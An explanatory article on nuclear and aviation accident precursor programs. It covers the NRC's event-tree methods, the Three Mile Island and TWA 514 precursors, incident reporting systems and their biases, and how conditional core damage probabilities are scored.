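# Accident precursor programs: estimating the probability of rare nuclear and aviation disasters from near misses

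## What an accident precursor is, and why safety agencies began to score them

An accident precursor is an observed event or condition that could have led to an accident if further failures had followed. Examples include a reactor that loses its outside electricity supply and shuts down safely on backup power, and an airliner that descends too early and passes just above a hill. Safety agencies study precursors because reactor meltdowns and airliner collisions are too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. A precursor program estimates how likely each event was to lead to an accident, then combines the estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has run its Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits the program with pioneering the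 field.

### What an accident-free record can prove

Suppose accidents occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in N years is then e^(−λN). This probability falls as the rate rises, so an accident-free record is evidence against high rates. Analysts conventionally reject any rate that would produce no accidents in N years less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they don't reject satisfies e^(−λN) = 0.05, which gives λN = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore about 3/N.

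N stands for exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. In aviation it may be the number of flights, and in nuclear power it is usually the number of reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so a fleet of 100 reactors adds 100 every year. A record of 1,000 reactor-years without an accident cannot show that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years.

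The American nuclear industry of the mid-1970s had much less than that. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), commercial reactors of the types then in use had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The bound is 3/200, or 1.5 in 100 per reactor-year. The study projected that about 100 plants would be running by 1980, and a rate at that bound would mean three meltdowns among them every two years. The accident record alone could not exclude a rate that high, though nobody thought the danger was so large. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without an accident, and by then the reactors would have changed too much to assume a constant rate.

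The rate remains very uncertain even after one accident. When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage in March 1979, American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. One accident in 400 reactor-years suggests a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. On the same assumptions as before, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 14 per 1,000. The ends differ by a factor of more than 200, so the interval is too wide to show whether plants are safe enough or whether they are improving.

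### An event tree with two barriers

Because accidents are rare, precursor analysis breaks them into steps, most of which happen more often than the full accident.

A reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water through its core even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years on average. This is the initiating event, a disturbance that requires safety systems to act. A barrier is any equipment, procedure or human action that can stop such an event from becoming an accident, and this plant has two. The first is a diesel generator that should start and run the pumps, but it fails 1 time in 50. If it fails, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam should take over, but that fails 1 time in 20. If both fail, the fuel overheats and the plant reaches the end state, the outcome whose probability the analyst wants to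 estimate. In this example, the end state is core damage, which means overheating that seriously damages the fuel, with or without a release of radioactivity.

An event tree is a diagram of these possibilities. It starts from the initiating event and branches at each barrier into success and failure, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives that path's probability.

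| Diesel generator | Steam-driven pump | Outcome | Probability per loss of power | Frequency per reactor-year | Expected number in 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | Safe | 0.98 | 0.098 | 98 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.019 | 0.0019 | 1.9 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The table holds two kinds of number. The 0.001 is a conditional accident probability, meaning that a plant that has lost its outside power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. It describes a single event and has no unit of time. The 0.0001 is a frequency, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and also depends on how often the power fails. A plant on a poor electricity grid could have the same conditional probability but ten times the frequency.

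The conditional probability also depends on what has already gone wrong. If the power fails and the diesel generator fails too, only the pump is left, and the probability of core damage rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A list of accidents would include neither the power failure alone nor the double failure, because both end safely, even though core damage is 50 times as likely after the double failure. A precursor also does not need an initiating event. A diesel generator that is broken for a month counts too, because the outside power might have failed during that month.

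The last column shows what the method gains. In 1,000 reactor-years, an observer of this imaginary fleet would probably see no core damage and could conclude only that the rate was below 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The observer would also see about 100 losses of power, including about two in which the diesel generator failed, and could add the results of routine pump tests. Those counts support an estimate near 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, one-thirtieth of that upper limit.

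That estimate, unlike the bound, assumes that the tree contains every important path and that the probabilities on its branches are right. Multiplying 1 in 50 by 1 in 20 is correct only if the pump is no more likely to fail when the diesel generator has failed than at other times. If one maintenance crew services both machines and sometimes makes the same mistake on each, the pump might fail in half of the cases in which the generator does. The generator would still fail 1 time in 50, but the conditional accident probability would be 1 in 100, ten times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it was a main point of dispute over the first large study of this kind.

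### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Two accidents in the 1970s showed the danger of leaving precursors unused. The President's Commission described a precursor to the nuclear accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve was on the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently trusted the level, and they wrongly interfered with the high-pressure injection system that was replacing the lost water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve behind it and ended the leak. The reactor had been running at 9 percent of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

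On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, which came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. An indicator light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The pressurizer level again misled them, and they cut the injection flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours and uncovered much of the core. The Commission concluded that, even with the valve open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not cut the injection flow.

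On an event tree, the two events share a leak and a barrier that the operators weakened. At Davis-Besse the crew found the leak sooner, and the fuel was giving off much less heat because the reactor happened to be at low power, which no one could count on the next time. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer saw this and, in an internal memorandum more than a year before Three Mile Island, put the conditional probability of an accident into words. He wrote that with the reactor at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible fuel damage.

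An NRC official also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent his own analysis of the misleading water level to both the manufacturer and the NRC. Both organizations had also investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither told other plants what operators should do. A numerical score would have helped single out the event from thousands of others, although three people had already understood the danger without one, and a score would not have forced anyone to send out a notice. The first precursor report, published in 1982, drew on about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, as Sattison recounts, and a regulator with that many reports needs some way to rank them.

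### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

In aviation, the warning came only weeks before the accident. On December 1, 1974, snow kept Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 from landing at Washington National Airport, and the captain diverted to Dulles, west of the city. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, describes the accident in *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. A controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was still 44 miles from the airport, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took the clearance as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. Their chart gave 3,400 feet as the minimum for that stretch, and the captain noticed this on the way down, but after a discussion the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 miles from the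 airport, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, another crew had misread the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) identifies them as a United Airlines crew. They landed normally and realized their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. Flight 514 struck the mountain at about 1,675 feet, some 125 feet below the altitude its crew meant to hold. With margins that small, the same error could end in a normal landing or a crash.

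United handled the report well by the standards of the time. It let pilots report anonymously, raised the matter with the control tower at Dulles, and reminded its own pilots to check minimum altitudes before descending. But no channel existed for passing the details on to other airlines, a gap that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System later filled when it opened in April 1976. The ambiguity was already known. TWA had written to the FAA about unclear approach clearances in 1970, and the accident investigators listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion, after several years of knowing about it, among the contributing factors. But TWA's pilots did not know that a competent crew had just made this mistake and nearly crashed while approaching Dulles, where they might land that same week.

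### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis Committee

When the warnings from Davis-Besse reached the NRC, the agency already had a method for assessing them. The Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400, was the first attempt to use event trees to calculate the accident risk of American commercial reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which began in 1972 and took 60 people, three years and about $4 million. As the NRC put it, the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", because no commercial plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

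Rasmussen's team borrowed much of its technique from the Department of Defense and NASA. They drew event trees for two broad types of accident, losses of coolant and "transients" (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down). To find the probability that a safety system would fail, they used fault trees, which work backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. The team concluded that the risk to the public was comparatively small, and estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction.

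Critics attacked both the study's result and the confidence with which the NRC presented it. In July 1977 the agency appointed an outside review group under H. W. Lewis, soon known as the Lewis Committee. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the committee judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more. But it was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimate of the probability of a core melt. Data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failure was inadequate. Other errors pushed the estimate up, such as giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident. The committee had no way to weigh these errors against each other, so it could not tell whether the estimate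 was too high or too low. It added that no one can prove an event tree complete, so any such calculation stays open to revision.

One member, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that anyone could apply the method well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was "well below the limit set by experience". That limit is essentially the 3/N bound. His objection is central because whatever an event tree adds to the record of experience depends on the quality of the tree.

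The committee also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the finding of its own study, WASH-1400, that small leaks, transients and human errors contributed importantly to the risk. The committee's report appeared in September 1978. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined a transient, a small leak and a human error. The President's Commission afterwards found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks. It also concluded from WASH-1400's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had completed by then.

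### From recommendation to program

The Lewis Committee recommended that the NRC analyze precursors as they arose, using the approach of WASH-1400. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee also wanted other experts to review each analysis. The proposal addressed several of the committee's own criticisms. Real events provide data on how often equipment fails. They also reveal shared causes of failure and unusual sequences that no analyst had thought to include, because hidden connections in a plant affect what happens even when the model omits them.

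Sattison dates the start of the program to the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island, and places it in the NRC's Division of Risk Analysis. In its 2024 description, the NRC instead says the program began in the office that evaluated operating data. An internal memorandum, *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983), is more consistent with Sattison's account. Minogue, then director of the NRC's research office, described that office as the sponsor of the work.

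Minogue also recalled that the NRC had at first left the program's objective "purposely" vague so that its analysts could experiment. By 1983 the agency had settled on three aims, which he ranked by usefulness. The first was to identify the events most likely to have led to severe core damage. The second was to find accident sequences that existing risk studies had missed or predicted badly. The third was to estimate how often systems failed and how often core damage should be expected, as a check on those studies. Minogue trusted the core damage frequency least of the program's results, although it had attracted the most attention. Analysts can count initiating events directly, but their figures depend more on extrapolation the farther they move along an event tree, and core damage is at the end.

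## How events are reported and screened in nuclear power and aviation

Analysts can score only the events they know about. In nuclear power, the law requires the company that runs the plant to report them. Aviation also needs other sources, because often only the crew knows what went wrong on a flight, and they may be reluctant to report it if they broke a rule.

### The licensee event report

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.73 (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*), requires a company licensed to operate a nuclear plant to send the NRC a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain events. A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires operators to notify the agency immediately of some events so that it can respond to an emergency. Precursor analysts use the written reports, which come later.

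Most reportable events concern barriers. The operator must report an unplanned shutdown of the reactor, an unplanned start of emergency cooling or emergency power, and any period in which the plant ran outside its technical specifications (the operating limits in its license). It must also report anything that could have prevented a system from shutting down the reactor, removing its heat or containing its radioactivity. Another clause covers common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables two independent trains (parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same job). Events must be reported at any power level, so a valve that sticks open at 9 percent power, as at Davis-Besse in 1977, is as reportable as one that sticks open at full power.

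The report has to contain most of what an analyst needs to place the event on an event tree, including the times, the equipment that was already out of service, the cause of each failure and how the staff discovered it. It also lists the remaining barriers, which are the other systems that could have done the failed equipment's job. The narrative must be clear to a reader who knows nuclear plants but has never studied this one.

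Under the rule, an operator need not report the failure of a single component as a lost safety function if redundant equipment in the same system was working. A report is still due if the component stayed broken for longer than the technical specifications allow. Without this exemption, the NRC would receive reports of many faults that plants are designed to withstand.

### Screening the reports

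The NRC pays Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, to read the reports. In its description of the program, the NRC puts the number at about 100 to 200 a year in recent years. The laboratory's reviewers keep a report if it meets at least one of five criteria:

- The reactor shut down unexpectedly and there was a further complication, such as two control rods that failed to insert or a safety system that was out for maintenance.
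- The reactor shut down because of an initiating event that can lead to core damage, such as a loss of outside power or a leak of coolant.
- At least one train of an important safety system, such as emergency power or emergency cooling, lost its function.
- The operator's own risk assessment put the probability of core damage, or the increase in it, at 1 in a million or more.
- The reviewer judges from experience that the event could have led to core damage.

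No one can prove that a checklist or an event tree is complete, so the last criterion lets a reviewer keep an event that no one foresaw when writing the list.

Reports that pass go to an NRC analyst, who can often dismiss them without a detailed model. The analyst may find that the equipment was degraded but would still have worked, or that it was out of service for less time than the license allows. A rough calculation may also be enough, because if pessimistic assumptions give a low probability, a more careful calculation would not change the decision.

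*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes several such cases. At the Dresden plant, workers found air in the pipes of a high-pressure cooling system and cleared it in 38 minutes. A contractor later concluded that the system would have worked anyway, and the company withdrew its report. At Hatch, electronic noise from a failed circuit card shut off a similar system for about four hours. The plant's license allowed it to be out of service for 14 days, so the analyst dismissed the event without a calculation. At Watts Bar, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one cooling train while the other was out for maintenance, leaving the plant with neither for four minutes. Inspectors rated the mistake as having very low safety significance, and the analyst accepted their rating.

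A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 also failed to qualify as a precursor. The fire burned for 41 minutes, the reactor shut down, and half of the plant's safety equipment lost outside power before a diesel generator took over. The analyst used a risk model of the plant to estimate a core damage probability of 6 in a million. That would have been high enough for a case of broken equipment, but the program sets a higher threshold for initiating events, which was 18 in a million at Waterford. A failed gasket that let oil leak from a diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant did qualify. The generator had been unfit for service for 195 days, though nothing had happened that required it.

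Operators filed 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141 of them and left 24 for analysis. Analysts rejected 16 of those, and the other eight produced nine precursors, because the program counts each reactor separately and one report concerned a diesel generator that served two reactors at the Susquehanna plant. The year's tenth precursor had no licensee event report. In October a diesel generator at Waterford failed during a 24-hour test, and the NRC learned of the failure's importance through an inspection. According to Hunter's figures, the generator had been unfit for 94 days. A list built from operators' reports alone would have missed this case, which was still preliminary when the annual report appeared. Inspectors also supplied the risk rating for seven of the other nine precursors. The NRC accepts their ratings unless the event involved an initiating event or several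 separate failures.

### Failures that overlapped in time

Before dismissing an event, the analyst may have to check what else was broken at the time. In the imaginary plant from the event-tree example, if outside power fails while the diesel generator is broken, the steam-driven pump will usually save the core. If the pump is broken in the same week, the plant has no backup left. Two faults that look tolerable in separate reports may therefore be serious in combination.

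The NRC calls these overlaps "windowed events". In one of its examples, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it could not have worked at any time since the last successful test. The plant's other generator was out for planned maintenance for five days of that month, so both were unavailable during those days, and the staff had no way of knowing it at the time. In another example, a reactor shuts down and everything works. Twenty days later, a backup cooling pump fails a test, and engineers find that the shutdown was riskier than it had appeared because the pump would also have failed then if the plant had needed it.

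Analysts look for overlaps by searching the plant's other reports, going back at most a year. They now work faster, so they sometimes finish an analysis before a relevant later report arrives, and they do not reopen finished analyses. If the later report passes the first screening, its own analysis will include the overlap; otherwise, the overlap may go unnoticed.

The exemption for single failures leaves a bigger gap. Operators do not usually file a report when one train of several fails, so a search of operators' reports cannot find those failures. How dangerous such a failure was depends on what else was broken at the time, which is what analysts search the reports to determine. They partly fill the gap by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists.

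### What aviation's sources record

Aviation also has mandatory reporting. American operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the accident investigation agency, of every accident and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. European law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report a longer list of occurrences, normally within 72 hours. Mandatory reporting works less well for events that may go unnoticed, such as a misread instruction or a late turn that the crew corrected.

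Such corrected errors are valuable to a precursor program. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine failure, which puts the pilot under pressure. Some pilots react too slowly. Others could learn from flights on which the crew acted in time, but accident records do not include those flights. Several other sources record some of these events.

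| Source | Where the information comes from | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Operators, crews and controllers | Events on a legal list | Minor events and those nobody noticed |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anyone in aviation, writing to NASA | What people did and why, in their own words | Events that nobody chose to report |
| Airline voluntary reports | Employees, writing to their own airline | Much the same, with follow-up by the airline | Unreported events and other airlines' events |
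| Flight-data monitoring | Recorders on board | Speed, height, controls and engines throughout a flight | The crew's reasons and most nearby traffic |
| Radar tracks | Surveillance from the ground | The distance between aircraft | Events in the cockpit and flights outside coverage |

In flight-data monitoring, airlines collect the same kind of measurements from ordinary flights that investigators recover after a crash. Software searches the recordings for times when the aircraft went outside set limits, for example by approaching too fast or descending too steeply. Analysts can use radar tracks to find every loss of separation in the covered airspace, whether or not the pilots or controllers noticed it.

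The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) pools these sources, including flight data and voluntary reports that airlines contribute on condition that the data do not identify them. Pooling lets analysts look for a problem across many airlines and compare flight data with crews' reports of the same kind of event. A recorder would have logged the United crew's early descent towards Dulles in 1974, but only the crew could explain that they thought the clearance allowed it.

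### Confidential reports and limited immunity

People will not describe their own mistakes to an agency that can punish them for it. The FAA found this out in 1975, when it set up a reporting program and received no reports in the first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself if it wanted the system to work. NASA, which had no power over pilots' licenses, took on that role. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA runs it.

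To protect people who file reports, NASA removes identifying details before a report enters the database, and the FAA may not ask who was involved. The FAA's *AC 00-46E*, an earlier edition of its guidance on the system, recorded no breach of confidentiality in more than 34 years. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, to discipline anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

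The second part is limited immunity, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days, as AVweb's *NASA Forms* explains from the current guidance. The violation must have been inadvertent, and NASA lists other conditions, including that the pilot has had no finding of a violation in the previous five years. Immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports about these to the authorities with the sender's name attached, so pilots should not send them.

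The bargain therefore covers honest mistakes that ended safely, which are the near misses that precursor programs study. Airlines offer their staff similar terms in their voluntary programs. Nuclear operators get no such bargain, and an event they report may lead to an inspection finding against them. The difference makes sense because a reactor shutdown leaves records that NRC inspectors can read, whereas a misunderstanding between two pilots may leave no trace if neither mentions it.

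### Why reports cannot give a rate

Immunity brings in more reports, but it also affects which events people report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports* acknowledges that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. The waiver gives them a stronger reason to report an error that broke a rule than an equally dangerous one that broke none. The FAA mentions other influences, including whether people know about the system and how serious they thought the event was.

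The number of reports equals the number of flights, times the chance of an event on each flight, times the chance that someone reports the event. Suppose that aircraft make 100,000 approaches to an airport in a year and descend too low on 200 of them. The table compares that year with three scenarios for the next.

| | Descents that were too low | Share reported | Reports | Rate from flight recorders |
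|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 10% | 20 | 2 per 1,000 approaches |
| Next year, if crews become twice as willing to report | 200 | 20% | 40 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Next year, if low descents double | 400 | 10% | 40 | 4 per 1,000 |
| Next year, if low descents halve and willingness doubles | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1 per 1,000 |

An analyst with only the reports cannot distinguish a doubling in willingness to report from a doubling in danger, since both produce 40 reports. In the last row, the danger has halved but the count has not changed. Knowing the number of approaches does not help, because dividing 40 reports by 100,000 approaches doesn't show what share of events were reported. Willingness could easily double after a publicity campaign or a well-known crash, which is also when people are most likely to check the numbers for signs of danger.

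Flight recorders avoid this problem because they run whether or not anything goes wrong. Analysts can count normal approaches as well as low descents, and an event's chance of being in the data does not depend on how the crew felt about it. Missing recordings do not make the rate unsound unless they are more common on bad flights. The rate applies only to the airlines and aircraft that the data cover, and a small operator without a monitoring program may have a very different rate. It also depends on a stable definition. If an airline changes the height at which its software flags a descent, the count will change even if crews fly the same way as before.

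NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify the reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System database and cannot confirm their details. The FAA warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. It recommends using the reports to identify hazards and accident precursors, but advises against using them to determine distributions or trends.

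The public database involves a further selection, because the system's analysts used their judgment to choose which reports to publish in full. The system received 219,092 reports from 2008 to 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit safety organization. Air traffic controllers wrote an estimated 22 percent of the published reports, compared with 13 percent of all reports received. Counting entries in the database would therefore overestimate controllers' share of the reports received, which itself depends on who chose to report.

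A single report can still be useful. One account of a crew misreading the Dulles clearance was enough to show that a competent crew could misread it, and an airline could have warned its pilots without knowing how often this happened. Precursor programs need such discoveries because analysts can add a path to an event tree only after someone has thought of it. They can then use recorded data to find out how often the event happens, provided that software can recognize it in the data.

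NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service tried to estimate event rates by interviewing samples of pilots about their recent flights, so that the answers would not depend on who volunteered. The National Academies explained that the ideal sample would have come from a list of all flights, but that collecting data this way was not economical or even feasible. NASA sampled pilots from a public register instead. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, found that the resulting sample contained too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones. Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that the council had concluded the data should not be used to measure rates or trends. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Aviation Safety*, judged that the survey's design followed accepted principles, but also warned that the data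 might not represent the pilots it was meant to cover.

Mandatory reporting depends less on people's willingness to report, but a regulator can change the number of reports by changing the rule. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, found that American plants filed 3,861 licensee event reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal year 2013. The NRC rewrote the reporting rule in 1984 and amended it in 2001. Lochbaum, a critic of the industry who was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributed most of the fall to higher reporting thresholds, which kept minor events out of the system, rather than to safer plants or concealment.

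The same change also raised the share of events considered by the program that became precursors, from 0.42 percent between 1969 and 2005 to 3.7 percent in fiscal year 2013. The NRC had stopped collecting many of the events that its analysts would have thrown out anyway, so precursors made up a larger share of what remained. The rise did not reflect a ninefold increase in danger at the plants. Dividing precursors by reactor-years avoids this distortion, because the number of reactor-years does not depend on how many reports operators file.

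## Scoring a nuclear event: the conditional probability of core damage

Analysts score every event that passes the screening with a probability of core damage. If an initiating event occurred, they calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance that core damage would have followed. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, they calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time the fault lasted. They write these small probabilities as powers of ten, such as 10⁻⁶ for 1 in a million and 10⁻³ for 1 in a thousand.

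### The plant's risk model

The NRC keeps a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model for each plant and runs it in a program called SAPHIRE, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page. A SPAR model has an event tree for each kind of initiating event. Each branch has a fault tree, whose "basic events", such as a pump that fails to start or an operator who fails to open a valve, each have a probability. SAPHIRE finds the combinations of basic events that lead to core damage and adds up their probabilities. With the inputs unchanged, the result is the plant's ordinary core damage frequency. To score an event, the analyst changes the inputs to match what happened.

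The program started with much cruder models. To score events from 1969 to 1979, Sattison explains, analysts had one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor types. Each set covered four initiating events: a loss of the main feedwater (the water that carries heat away from the reactor), a loss of outside power, a small coolant leak and a break in a steam line. These trees ignored most differences between plants. They were adequate for estimating the risk of the whole industry, which was then the aim, but not for judging what an event meant at a particular plant. In the mid-1980s analysts began to group similar plants into classes, and for events in 1994 they had 75 plant-specific models in SAPHIRE. The NRC thinks the older calculations were usually reasonable but may have overestimated some events. Scores from the 1970s and 2020s are therefore not strictly comparable.

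Plant operators have their own risk models. In *Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum SRM-M020319*, Travers (2002), then the NRC's executive director for operations, compared these with the agency's SPAR models for its commissioners. The operators' fault trees were more detailed, but tests of the SPAR models at the plants suggested that this made little difference to the calculated risk. SPAR models use the NRC's own figures for how often initiating events occur, equipment fails and people make mistakes, so the agency can check the operators' figures independently.

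### A loss of outside power, step by step

Suppose the imaginary plant from the event-tree example gets a second diesel generator. Either generator, A or B, can run the plant's pumps, and each fails 1 time in 50. The steam-driven pump remains as a backup and fails 1 time in 20.

Core damage can happen in two ways, both of which begin with the generators failing. If the pump also fails, the crew has about an hour to restore electricity before the core is damaged, and fails to do so 2 times in 5. If the pump works, the crew has several hours, until the batteries that power the pump's controls run out, and fails only 1 time in 50.

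One day the outside power fails. Generator A does not start, generator B does, and the power returns with no harm done. The analyst scores the event as follows:

1. Treat the loss of power as certain, because it happened. How often the power fails no longer matters.
2. Set generator A to failed.
3. Leave generator B and the steam-driven pump at their ordinary failure probabilities, even though B worked.
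4. Raise B's failure probability to allow for common-cause failure, since whatever stopped A might also affect B.
5. Estimate the chance that the crew would have failed to restore power in time.
6. Multiply along each path that ends in core damage and add the results.

For step 4, suppose 1 generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both machines. Once A has failed, B has a 1 in 20 chance of failing for the same reason and a nearly 1 in 50 chance of failing for a separate reason, so its total chance of failing is about 0.07. The last row of the table gives the score for this event. The other rows show what the score would have been if A had started or had been out of service for planned maintenance.

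| Generator A | Chance that both generators are out | Pump fails and power is not back within an hour | Pump works but power is not back before the batteries run out | CCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 0.0014 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Out for planned maintenance | 0.02 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Failed to start | 0.07 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |

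A's failure makes the score 50 times higher than if A had started. It also makes the score 3.5 times higher than if A had been out for maintenance, even though the plant had only one working generator in either case, because a failure, unlike planned maintenance, is evidence that B might fail too. B did start that day, but contaminated fuel, for example, might have stopped A at once and B an hour later.

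### Barriers that worked

In the third step, which is the least intuitive, the analyst gives generator B a chance of failing even though it ran. The score estimates how often core damage would follow if the same failures happened many times, and B would not start every time. If the analyst treated B's success as certain, both paths to core damage would have a probability of zero, and so would the score. Every other event that ended safely would also score zero, and the program would have nothing to rank. Similarly, the United crew that descended too early towards Dulles in 1974 landed safely, but the TWA crew that did the same six weeks later crashed.

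Under this rule, the analyst takes the failures that happened as given, but allows for the chance that whatever worked could have failed. This is the right way to judge how serious one event was. But it also means that a score is not a fraction of an accident that the plant has already had, which causes problems when analysts add scores together.

### Credit for the crew

Operators respond as an accident develops, so a score that ignored their actions would be too high. The NRC's analysts first calculate the score without credit for recovering from equipment failures. They then consider whether the crew could have repaired the failed equipment in time or done its job another way.

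The company that runs a plant can propose such actions when it reviews an analysis, but the NRC wants evidence. In the agency's example, a reactor shuts down and one train of the auxiliary feedwater system, the backup supply of cooling water, is unavailable. The company replies that a standby feedwater system could have taken over. The NRC will count the standby system if the plant's safety documents describe it, procedures for using it existed at the time, the operators had trained on it, and earlier analyses show that there would have been enough time to use it. Equipment and procedures that the company added after the event do not count, because the score concerns the plant as it was that day.

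The analyst must also consider whether the extra action could do harm. People who are starting the standby system cannot repair the auxiliary pumps at the same time, so attempting one recovery may make the other less likely.

### When nothing has happened yet

If no initiating event occurs, the analyst runs the model twice, once as usual and once with the broken equipment set to failed, and compares the two core damage frequencies. The score is the difference multiplied by the time the fault lasted:

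ΔCDP = (frequency with the fault − ordinary frequency) × duration

Suppose a plant's ordinary core damage frequency is 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year and rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year with one generator broken, an increase of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the generator was broken for 96 days, or 0.26 years, the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) is about 1 × 10⁻⁵.

A generator at the Susquehanna plant was out of service for the same 96 days in 2024, according to Hunter's annual report. NRC inspectors rated its failure "White", which corresponds to a ΔCDP between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Dividing by 96 days, or about 0.26 years, gives an increase in core damage frequency of between about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

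Unlike a CCDP, a ΔCDP depends on how often initiating events happen, so a broken generator adds less to the score where the grid is reliable. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) recorded no losses of outside power at American plants in 2023. It also found that weather caused 33 percent of the losses from 2009 to 2023, up from 16 percent in the previous 22 years. A plant's exposure to storms can therefore greatly affect the score of a fault unrelated to weather.

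The analyst also has to avoid double-counting risk when other equipment was down for maintenance, because the model already includes ordinary maintenance. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator had been broken for three months, during which the other was out for maintenance for 15 hours. The model's probability of a generator being in maintenance is 1.48 percent, or about 32 hours in three months, so the 15 hours need no adjustment. In another example, the second generator was out for 7 of the 15 days in which the first was broken. The model includes only about five hours of maintenance in 15 days, so the analyst calculates the risk separately for eight days with one generator broken and seven with both unavailable, then adds the results.

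If the reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, the analyst should calculate both a CCDP and a ΔCDP and use the higher.

### Thresholds

The program applies three thresholds to both kinds of score.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Name | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10⁻⁶ | Precursor | Counted in the program's annual report |
| At least 10⁻⁴ | Important precursor | The program tracks its rate separately |
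| At least 10⁻³ | Significant precursor | The NRC reports it to Congress |

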